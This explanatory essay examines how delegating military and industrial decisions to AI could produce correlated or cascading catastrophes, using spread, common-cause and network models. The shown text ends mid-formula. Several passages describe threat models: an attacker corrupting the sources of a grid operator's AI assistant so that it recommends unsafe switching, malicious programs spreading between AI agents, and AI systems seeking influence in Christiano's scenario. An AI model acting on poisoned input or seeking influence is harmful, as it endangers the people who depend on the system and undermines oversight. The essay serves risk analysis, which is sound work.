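# Catastrophic failure from delegating military and industrial decisions to AI

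## What the concern is and how it arose

Armed forces, power companies, banks and computing firms hand a growing share of their decisions to automated systems, many of which act faster than people can check them. A *delegated decision* is one that an automated system makes, or shapes so strongly that people rarely change it. The concern is that many delegated decisions could go wrong together, or that one wrong decision could set off others, causing more damage than any single faulty machine could. This concern draws on two familiar kinds of failure: computer *worms*, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without anyone's help, and blackouts that spread from one failed power line across a whole region.

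In an invented example, the clock on a navigation satellite fails, and the satellite starts to broadcast a time that is ten seconds wrong. Only some of a power company's substations set their clocks by it, so the readings from the two ends of a healthy power line stop matching. The protection software treats the mismatch as a fault and opens the line. An air-defence unit eighty kilometres away uses the same signal to combine reports from several radars. A single airliner now appears as two aircraft, one of which does not answer radio calls, and the software marks that one as hostile and recommends firing. The crew would normally call the civilian air-traffic centre, but the centre lost power when the line opened.

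The air-defence half of this example resembles a real event. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery reacted to a missile track that did not exist and fired a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. Scharre, a defence analyst at the think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts the incident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which deals only with weapons. The link to the power company is invented, and much of the dispute over the concern is about how common and strong such links are.

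### Grades of delegation

"Industrial" loosely covers civilian power, factories, transport, finance and computing services. These overlap with what *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in essential services, calls critical infrastructure. The automation ranges from fixed rules in a relay to *AI agents*, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

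How much an organisation delegates is a matter of degree. Scharre's sorting, made for weapons, carries over to substations and trading desks:

- The system advises. It does its part of the task, then stops and waits for a person to approve the next step. This is *decision support*, and the person is "in the loop".
- The system acts unless a person vetoes. The person is "on the loop", watching, and can halt the machine.
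- The system acts alone. Nobody can see what it is doing in time to correct it. Scharre's homely example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out on coming home whether it worked.

The grade on paper can differ from the grade in practice. A driver who is allowed to grab the wheel of an autonomous car in dense motorway traffic has, in Scharre's words, "merely the illusion of control". People who only approve a machine's recommendations are in a similar position because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. This is why the definition of a delegated decision includes the word "shapes". Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, likewise advised armed forces to avoid both systems without a person in the loop and systems in which people choose based on algorithmic recommendations.

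The grade matters mainly because it determines how long a fault can continue before it is corrected. Scharre measures a system's "damage potential" by the danger of its task and the time between the start of a failure and its correction. He compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and chooses its own target. If both weapons had a flaw that made them mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the crew with HARMs could stop after the first mistaken shot, but it might be impossible to recall the Harpies already in the air.

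Copies of one program also share its flaws, so Scharre counts the damage that every copy in service could do at once. He argues that soldiers make different mistakes from one another, and that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one together. This slightly overstates the difference, because human variety protects an organisation only to the extent that people use their own judgement. Crews who share a training manual can share an error, and the US Army investigation of the Patriot shootings, which Scharre cites, criticised a culture of unquestioning trust in the system.

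### Failing together and setting one another off

A *correlated failure* is several systems failing together more often than they would if their failures were independent. It can arise in two ways, which need different remedies.

In a *common-mode failure*, one shared weakness disables several systems without any of them affecting another. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the backup generators started as they should. But the generators all stood on low ground, and when waves of more than forty feet came over the thirty-foot flood walls, the water disabled twelve of the thirteen.

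A *cascade* is a failure that spreads because each failed part causes others to fail. In 1979, at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The reactor began to overheat, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck, letting a third of the water in the core escape. A separate mistake contributed to the cascade: somebody had earlier left a valve closed in the emergency cooling line. According to Scharre, the whole sequence took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

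That gap between seconds and hours comes from *tight coupling*, which means that parts are linked so directly that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on it, which Scharre applies to weapons. Perrow argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, accidents may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough time, and in that sense "normal". This is a weak forecast, because any event with a fixed chance above zero becomes likely over a long enough time, and the theory gives neither the rate nor the size of the accidents. It does identify two features to look for, complexity and tight coupling. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) connects the theory to delegation, noting that accidents of this kind also happen in systems that people run by hand, but that automation can tighten the coupling between parts and speed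 their actions up to machine pace.

Cascades get worse with a higher *spread ratio* (R), the average number of further failures that one failure causes. Common-mode failure gets worse with *monoculture*, wide reliance on the same software, model or supplier. Thapa and colleagues point out that a compromise anywhere in the chain of data, models and cloud services behind an AI system can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. Cutting links between organisations would slow a cascade but leave them exposed to a failure at a shared supplier. In the invented case, the bad time signal caused a common-mode failure by misleading the substations and the radars separately, and the blackout then disabled the air-traffic centre in a cascade.

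### From a fault to a catastrophe

For any of this to end in catastrophe, five things have to happen.

1. Initial fault. A broken sensor, a software bug, a bad update or an intruder leads at least one automated system to a wrong decision.
2. Spread. The error reaches other systems, through a shared weakness, a cascade or both.
3. Failed intervention. Nobody stops it in time, and neither does a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts automated activity when some measured value passes a limit.
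4. Large-scale harm. People die in large numbers, or lose the services that keep them alive. A failure can spread very widely and still cost little except money.
5. Failed recovery. The damage outlasts the fault. One possible reason is that nobody has kept up a *manual fallback*, the practised ability to run a system by hand when its automation is off.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar test. Anyone who claims that a single action could start such a cascade must specify the action, how its effects would spread and which barriers would have to fail, which corresponds to the first three steps. The paper also notes that systems with the same model or data can make the same errors without coordinating. It adds that no AI need stay active during the cascade, because the failures can continue through existing dependencies, so switching off the faulty system may come too late.

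Thapa and colleagues describe a case that follows part of this path. A grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant, which draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. The assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Neighbouring systems come under strain, other tools reuse the bad information, and it is unclear whether the vendor or the operator should fix the problem. All of this is believable, but the case ends with a grid in trouble and a slow repair, and Thapa and colleagues do not claim that it leads to mass death. Much of the literature likewise covers the early steps in detail and the last two only briefly.

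Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the initial fault has a one in ten chance of following from the step before. One fault in ten thousand would then lead to catastrophe. The world's automated systems surely produce more than ten thousand faults a year, and no catastrophe has followed, so at least some of the steps must be much less likely than one in ten. The steps also depend on each other, which multiplying their separate odds would miss. In the invented case, one false signal produced the bad recommendation and also led to the blackout, which cut off the telephone that would have exposed the error.

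"Catastrophe" also needs to be defined by scale. *Severe disruption* is harm that stays local or regional. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) give the examples of failures that disrupt a city's traffic management or cause a regional power cut, and estimate that harms at this level affect up to hundreds of thousands of people. For a *global catastrophe*, the most usable threshold comes from *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), which is at least one million deaths, across several regions of the world, within a span of minutes to several years. They acknowledge that any such threshold is contestable. Theirs lies between the two examples in an older definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which excluded an event with 10,000 deaths and included one with ten million. Grey and Segerie reserve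 "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, so writers who agree on the facts of an event may still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

A *permanent catastrophe* is one from which humanity never recovers, through either extinction or a lasting loss of what civilisation could have become. Whether a cascade leads to one depends on the fifth step, because a cascade could kill millions and still leave survivors who rebuild.

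### How the idea developed

The concern began with weapons. In a February 2016 report, Scharre considered what would happen if a whole fleet of autonomous weapons failed in the same way at once, and recommended teams of people and machines wherever possible. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggested that such teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. Scharre took the subject to a general audience with his book *Army of None* (2018), which he presented at a Carnegie Council event that May. In August 2018 Eckersley, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, shifted attention from one army's fleet to the interaction between rival armies. He feared that automated systems would react to each other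 and start conflicts by accident. Fighting that starts or grows in this way before people can stop it is now often called *flash war*. He also drew a lasting distinction between financial and communications systems, which can generally recover from cascading failures, and systems that select targets or answer incoming missiles, which may not get the chance.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano extended the concern from armies to whole societies. He described a "correlated automation failure" from which people could not recover, though the AI systems in his account also seek influence for themselves. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) listed automated military decisions as a possible source of new and more catastrophic errors, especially if competition leads states to automate too early. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023)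 illustrated the same concern with a story in which rival powers phase out human control, a system malfunctions, and the people in charge cannot diagnose the fault.

Maas and colleagues, in the same year, were more sceptical. They noted that researchers of global catastrophe had paid fairly little attention to military AI, and judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach the paper's threshold of a million deaths soon, because the weapons are expensive and states can build only so many. They thought AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons was considerably more dangerous, and sketched six hypothetical scenarios. Writers have continued to raise the broader concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), for instance, predicts that armed forces will deploy several models together and warns that this could lead to cascading failures.

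None of these works could cite an example, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened. That rules out a high probability but little else. If the chance were five per cent a year, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one. The past is also a poor sample because, as Scharre wrote in 2016, autonomous weapons generally did not exist. Permanent catastrophes are harder still to study because, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody can learn from one afterwards. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. It comes from models of how failures spread, from smaller past failures such as worms, blackouts, market crashes and weapons that hit the wrong target, and from experiments that put AI systems and people through staged crises.

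## Mathematical models of spreading and shared failure

Most mathematical arguments about this risk use one of four models. Engineers and physicists developed them for power lines, nuclear reactors and communication networks. The formulas are well understood, but the numbers people put into them mostly come from systems other than AI.

### Branching

Start with one failure. On average it causes R more, where R is the spread ratio. Each of those causes R more, which adds R², and so on. While R is below 1, the sum is finite:

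expected total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.9 the total is 10 failures, counting the first, and at R = 0.99 it is 100. When R is this close to 1, a small error in R causes a large error in the forecast.

When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, although a single fault can still die out by chance. Suppose each failure causes two more with probability 0.6 and otherwise causes none, so that R = 1.2. Two-thirds of faults then die out, and the other third keep spreading until nothing is left to fail. Now suppose one failure in a hundred causes 120 others and the rest cause none. R is still 1.2, but only about three faults in a thousand keep spreading. The owners of such a system could see hundreds of harmless faults and wrongly conclude that R was below 1. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports similarly uneven spreading among simulated AI agents, with a few agents causing most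 of the infections.

Power engineers have checked the branching model against real records. In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) applied it to nine years of outages on a system of about 200 lines. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) grouped 10,942 automatic outages, logged by one North American utility over 14 years, into cascades. They started a new cascade whenever an hour or more passed between outages, and a new generation within a cascade after any gap of more than a minute. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped at the first generation.

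The same records also show that a single fixed R is too simple. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that the longer a cascade has run, the more likely it is to continue. On the curve he fitted, about one cascade in six reaches a second generation, 38% of those reach a third, and just over half of those reach a fourth. With a fixed R below 1, the chance of continuing would level off, but on Dobson's curve it keeps rising, plausibly because each lost line weakens the grid. An estimated 3.7% of cascades that began in storms reached ten or more generations, compared with 0.4% of the rest, so an estimate based on calm days would understate the danger on stormy ones.

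For AI agents, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, split R into two factors:

R = contacts × adoption

"Contacts" is the number of other agents a faulty agent passes material to before it recovers or someone isolates it. "Adoption" is the chance that a recipient acts on what it receives. Five contacts with a 30% chance of adoption give R = 1.5, and halving either factor lowers R to 0.75. When several kinds of system pass faults to each other at different rates, the model uses a table of these values instead of a single number, but there is still one threshold at 1.

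### Growth against reaction time

R determines whether a failure grows, but not whether anyone has time to stop it. For that the usual formula is:

number affected = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here N₀ is the number affected at the start, t is the time until the growth stops, and d is the doubling time. If d is ten seconds and it takes one minute to stop the growth, the number affected doubles six times, a 64-fold rise. If d is an hour, the number rises by about 1% in the same minute.

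The rise depends only on the ratio of t to d. A failure that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold before a team that needs an hour can react, and so does a failure that doubles every ten seconds if the team needs a minute. In the second case, cutting the reaction time to thirty seconds reduces the rise to 8-fold.

The doubling time depends on R and on the time g that one failure takes to cause the next:

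d = g × ln 2 / ln R

With R = 1.2 and g of ten seconds, the number affected doubles about every 38 seconds. With the same R and g of one day, it doubles in just under four days, which leaves people time to discuss a response. Automation can therefore make a failure much more dangerous by coupling systems more tightly, which shortens g, even if R stays the same.

Thapa and colleagues measure reaction time up to containment, which includes detecting the problem, checking that the alarm is real, working out what it means, passing it upwards, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked. Reaction time is easy to underestimate because people tend to count only detection. An AI detector that shortens detection by a minute helps little if approval takes twenty minutes. For power lines, Dobson and colleagues give rough figures for the range: automatic protection finishes within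 a minute, and operators usually finish within an hour.

The formula applies only early in an outbreak. At a doubling time of ten seconds, an hour would bring 360 doublings, far more than the number of machines in the world allows. Growth slows as targets run out, a pattern researchers have measured in computer worms. By then, though, most of the damage may already have happened.

### Shared causes

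Common-mode failures need a different calculation. Suppose a hospital has three backup generators, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that hits all three, such as bad fuel from one delivery. Reliability engineers call that fraction β (beta), and with q for the failure rate of one unit they write:

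chance that all three fail = βq + [(1 − β)q]³

The first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The second is negligible, at less than one in a million. Having a tenth of failures share a cause therefore makes the total loss about a thousand times more likely.

A fourth generator would barely change the result, since the shared cause would disable it too. Cutting β from 10% to 1%, say by buying fuel from several suppliers, would make losing every generator about ten times less likely. The flooding at Fukushima shows how wrong it can be to assume that generators fail independently. If each of the thirteen had failed independently with a 1% chance, the chance of losing twelve or more would have been less than one in 10²².

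The β model is crude because it assumes that every shared cause disables all the units. Nuclear engineers also use more detailed versions, in which a cause may disable two units out of three. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, covers both kinds in its risk-assessment handbook, along with estimates of the parameters. Decades of failure records for pumps, valves and generators of similar design make these estimates possible.

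The calculation applies to AI systems that check each other's work. When three models review one targeting recommendation, they serve as three backups, and β is the fraction of their mistakes that all three make together. Researchers have begun to measure this fraction. If the models have the same developer or training data, there is little reason to expect β to be small.

### Networks that depend on each other

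A power station needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyses how this mutual dependence affects the way a system breaks down.

One model uses two networks with random links and pairs each node in one with a node in the other. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner also works. When some nodes are removed at random, their partners in the other network fail. This cuts off some of the partners' neighbours from the main cluster, so those neighbours fail too, along with their own partners in the first network. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

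Let a be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the share that still works at the end. For a single network:

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))

For two coupled networks with the same average number of links, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to:

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

The bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. A coupled node needs one in both networks, so the bracket is squared, which makes the collapse abrupt. In a single network, the working cluster shrinks smoothly as nodes are lost and reaches zero when p falls to 1/a. Two coupled networks keep a working cluster until p falls to 2.4554/a. At that point a fraction 1.2564/a of the nodes still works, and slightly more damage reduces it to zero.

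With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. Just before the collapse, 31% of the nodes still function, so an operator watching that figure would see a system that was damaged but still working.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, for a given average number of links, coupled networks with a few highly connected hubs are more fragile than coupled networks without them. A single network with hubs survives random damage well because the damage seldom hits a hub. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

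These results depend on the strong assumptions that every node has exactly one partner and no backup, whereas many real control centres have batteries and diesel generators. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also models networks that are only partly dependent on each other, which is closer to practice.

A more basic objection is that when a power line fails, its current reroutes across the whole grid according to physical laws, so the next line to overload may be far away rather than a neighbour. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared how many generators each node could still reach with how much power customers lost when the simulation followed the physics of current. The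 correlation between the two measures was only 0.477, and for random failures it was 0.21. Many disturbances that reduced these connections to generators by less than a tenth led to very large blackouts.

The choice of model could also mislead decisions about what to protect. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, attacks on the ten busiest nodes cut 72% of the power on average, compared with 20% for ten nodes chosen at random and about 5% for ten lightly used ones. An earlier study based only on the grid's connections had concluded that attacks on lightly used parts could do outsized damage.

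Hines and colleagues tested only models of single grids, but their objection also applies to the coupled pair, because Buldyrev and colleagues also let connections alone decide which nodes fail. Actual outages support the objection. In the 14-year record, 60% of the steps from one generation to the next led neither to the same line nor to a neighbouring one, and half covered more than 100 miles. Network models can still be useful, however. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) argues that outages do spread locally on a map of which lines affect which others, which differs from the map of the wires. Engineers need data from many past or simulated cascades to draw such a map.

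So the result on abrupt collapse is best read as a warning that mutual dependence can remove the gradual decline people rely on as a sign of coming failure. It does not give a threshold for any real grid, let alone one run partly by AI.

### Monoculture and what standardisation gains

Monoculture connects the model of spread with the model of shared causes. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against it in computing. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* summarises the report as arguing that only a move away from the Windows monoculture could prevent "massive, cascading failures". The comparison with farming was already in use. Geer later wrote, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that credit for the word probably belongs to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who used it in 1997.

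The branching model shows why this could be right. Suppose an infected computer reaches two others before someone cleans it, and the attack works only on one operating system. If 90% of computers run that system, R is 1.8 and the infection keeps spreading. If 40% run it, R is 0.8 and the infection dies out after about five machines. Partial diversity would therefore be enough if it brought R below 1.

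There is a good case for shared software, because it is often better. A large supplier can afford more testing, every user's bug report helps all the others, and one repair fixes every copy. Suppose ten power companies each write their own control program, and each program has a 2% chance of serious failure a year. If they all switch to a shared program with a 1% chance, the expected number of failures a year falls by half, from 0.2 to 0.1. But the chance that all ten companies fail in the same year rises to one in a hundred, from about one in 10¹⁷ when the programs are separate and fail independently.

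The better arrangement depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If ten failures are only ten times as bad as one, the companies should standardise. But if a company in trouble can usually borrow power and repair crews from its neighbours, ten failures at once are far worse than ten in different years, and the shared program may be the worse choice even though it is more reliable. The trade-off is harsher for armed forces, because an enemy can look for the shared flaw and wait to use it.

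Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. Under fairly general conditions, there are cases in which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the combined quality of their hires is lower than if both had relied on their own judgement.

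In a small example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors, each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, but when both do, the total value hired falls from about 2.483 to 2.472. This happens because the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same list, with the same errors. Its own ranking would have given it a fresh chance to spot a good candidate the first firm had missed.

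The loss in this example is under half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on such losses in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". The result also depends on firms competing for the same people, whereas two power companies that use the same forecasting model are not competing for one correct forecast. The lesson for grids and weapons is narrower. A second opinion is worth less when it comes from the same source as the first, even if that source is the most accurate available. The case against monoculture in critical systems therefore still rests mainly on rare shared failures, as Geer and colleagues argued.

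### The missing measurements

Hardly any of the numbers these models need are available for AI systems in real use. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R of 21 to 32 for a malicious program that spreads between AI agents, but it assumes both the number of contacts and the clean-up rate. Wu and colleagues note that measuring contact and recovery rates would require experiments on whole groups of monitored agents, and that testing whether one agent misleads another is not enough to determine R. An estimate of R between 0.9 and 1.1 would not show whether a fault typically ends after ten failures or could grow without limit.

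In power engineering, Dobson calculated that about 1,000 observed cascades would be enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. A single utility logs several hundred cascades a year, nearly all of them harmless. Nobody has a comparable log for AI. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources for their review of AI in essential services. They judged that 23 of these had something to contribute on spread between systems, compared with 157 on the new abilities AI gives to attackers and defenders. They call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse".

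The map of dependencies is also missing. Thapa and colleagues report that tools for listing the models, data and services inside an AI product are still immature, so an operator may not know which other companies rely on the same model. Without that list, nobody can estimate β or tell which networks are coupled. Even a good estimate would soon be out of date, because a supplier can replace the model behind a service overnight, whereas a pump stays the same for decades.

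Until someone measures these quantities, the models support only conditional claims. If a failure doubles in seconds and approval takes minutes, human approval will not contain it. If three AI reviewers share a tenth of their errors, adding a fourth of the same kind helps very little. These claims don't give the probability that such a failure will start. They don't give a death toll either, because all four models count failures rather than harm, so a hundred failed thermostats count the same as a hundred failed hospital generators.

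## Why decisions are delegated and how automated forces could escalate

Handing more decisions to machines creates more chances for the machines to fail together. Competition pushes armies and firms to do this even when everyone involved would prefer a slower pace.

### The incentive to decide faster

This table shows the results for two hypothetical rival states, A and B, that each choose whether people or machines make their fastest combat decisions. A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

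| | B relies on people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A relies on people** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by automating. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B relies on people, and 2 instead of 1 if B automates. B faces the same choice, so both automate and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had relied on people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence department website, applies the same logic to a war already under way. A state that thinks machines have removed its enemy's restraint may decide that its own restraint is dangerous, and strike first.

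In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) reports that he conceded a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the country to reconsider. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre quotes a blunter version, in which Work asks how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions, but faster.

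The table leaves out accidents. Suppose each state would lose 100 points in an accidental war, and each state that automates adds r to the chance of one. Automating gains a state one point but adds an expected loss of 100r points, so the state benefits only if r is below 1%. At r = 0.5%, each state still gains half a point by automating, but it ignores the added risk to its rival. Once both have automated, the chance of accidental war has risen by one percentage point, and each state ends up with 1 point instead of 3. If r were 2% and both governments believed it, neither would automate. The incentive therefore depends on what leaders believe about accidents, and a state whose leaders think r is below 1% when it is higher will automate against its own interest.

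Rivals who face this choice repeatedly could in principle keep each other restrained, but only if each could see what the other was doing. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remote-controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from the outside, because the difference can be a single software setting.

### The case for delegation

Speed is the best reason to delegate. A missile that flies at the speed of sound and first appears 25 kilometres away arrives in just over a minute. If four come at once from different directions, a crew that insists on approving each shot has less than twenty seconds per missile, and everyone aboard could die. Warships have had automatic defences for this situation since the 1980s, and Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries use them.

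Radio links are another reason to let drones make their own decisions. An enemy can jam the link to a remote-controlled drone or use it to find the drone, and even a good link adds a delay between the operator's command and the drone's response. A drone that needs no link avoids all three problems and needs fewer people to operate it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre says that tens of thousands of drones are on the front lines in Ukraine, most of them remote-controlled, and that each of those needs its own operator. With enough autonomy, one person could launch a hundred drones.

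Machines also don't get tired or frightened. Advocates cited by Altmann and Sauer argue that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could wait before returning fire, whereas a soldier might shoot too soon. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes software that pauses an attack when it detects civilians. Scharre thinks image recognition could become better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. He is more doubtful that it could tell whether a man with a rifle is an enemy, since in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits.

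Much military automation is routine. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces used a program called DART to plan transport and supplies, and the Pentagon's research agency claimed that the program had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. Planning software like this is unlikely to start a war.

The case for delegating decisions to a machine is strongest when the task is narrow. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles repeats one action against objects with nobody inside, and it runs for short periods. A drone that searches a city for hours can fail in far more ways. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that weapon autonomy has military benefits but argues that, without limits, its strategic and ethical risks outweigh them.

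Firms face similar incentives. If a trading firm waits for a person to approve each order, the price will have moved by the time the order is placed, and an online shop that changes its prices by hand will lose sales to one that uses a program. Security teams face similar pressure when an attacker's software can cross a network in seconds. Some industrial decisions have to be automated even without a rival. For example, a relay has to disconnect a faulty power line within a fraction of a second, or the fault will damage equipment.

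Firms differ from armies in two ways. A regulator can impose the same speed limit on every firm in a market, which removes the advantage of going faster. But a firm can leave other people to bear much of the losses from its failures, which weakens its incentive to prevent them. For example, a power company that saves money on control-room staff does not pay for all the damage if its failure causes a blackout in a neighboring area.

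### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives a reason to expect some of this delegation to go wrong however careful people are. *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are simple when parts affect each other in a familiar order, as on an assembly line, and complex when they affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Coupling can be tight or loose, and a loosely coupled system leaves time to correct most mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

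Unplanned interactions and tight coupling are dangerous together because they need opposite kinds of management. People close to the problem need freedom to improvise when parts interact in unplanned ways, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so they also need a fixed drill. Perrow argued that no organisation can do both well. Automation favours the drill, since conventional software very quickly carries out the responses its designers foresaw. A learning system may have a wider range of responses, but its operators are less able to predict which one it will use.

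The accident at Three Mile Island shows that a person's authority over such a system may not be enough to control it. According to Scharre, the control room had about 2,000 alarms. A repair tag for unrelated equipment hid the light that would have shown that a valve was closed, and the light for the stuck relief valve had failed. The operators had full authority to act, but they could not work out what was happening, and some of their actions were wrong.

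In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, which had very few accidents even though Perrow's theory suggested they were bound to fail. They credited spare equipment, overlapping duties, constant training, leaders who put safety before output, and a habit of letting whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

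Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose these forces as a hard case for Perrow's theory, because they had never set off a nuclear weapon or started a war by accident. In the archives he found many dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights.

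Another of Sagan's cases shows that backups can create new dangers. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None of them produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had destroyed the base, it would have looked to commanders in the United States very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

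Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted normal accident theory better. High-reliability theorists can fairly answer that every one of these incidents stopped short of disaster, and nobody knows how close any of them came. But the way they stopped matters for delegation, because the officer in Wisconsin had time to reach his car, and the pilots could see his headlights and wait. High reliability also depends on practice, such as the thousands of landings a carrier's crew can rehearse, and two rival armies cannot practice how their secret programs will react to each other.

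### How a flash war could start

Perrow wrote mainly about systems whose operators all want them to be safe. Scharre points out that military systems also face enemies who keep their software secret, send false data and look for predictable behaviour to exploit. If a drone always fires back at whatever seems to have shot at it, an enemy who learns this could trick it into hitting a third party.

The flash-war argument combines this with speed. Its name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped drive down US share prices within minutes. Altmann and Sauer describe a political crisis in which two states have placed drone swarms close to each other. Whichever swarm fires first may destroy the other, so each side programs its drones to dodge or fire back within a fraction of a second of detecting signs of an attack. One side's software then mistakes a glint of sunlight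 for a rocket flame and fires. The other side's software detects this real attack and fires back, and from then on both programs may be working as designed.

People would probably handle the same situation differently from a program. Scharre notes that a commander can give troops a vague order, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to interpret it on the spot. A program needs that order turned into a rule beforehand, and nobody can test the rule against an enemy program they haven't seen. Crises are also unusual by nature, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-powered weapons.

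Battlefields have no equivalent of the authority that can halt trading in a market, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). By the time the two governments learn of the clash, each has suffered losses and has evidence that the other side attacked, so calling a halt may look like giving in.

Something similar can happen even if machines don't do the firing. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer Says, “War”*, distinguish two ways AI can enter a decision to go to war: automated self-defence, as in the swarm example, and decision support for leaders. Decision support works more slowly, but the conflict escalates in the same way if both governments' software recommends a stronger reply each time and both leaders accept.

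Altmann and Sauer also warn about deliberate attacks. Swarms put no pilots at risk, could be cheap, and are hard to stop because they can attack from many directions at once. Together, these features give an advantage to the side that attacks first, even if every machine works perfectly.

### A simple model of replies

Suppose each side answers every attack with k times the force it has just received. After n exchanges:

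force = first attack × kⁿ

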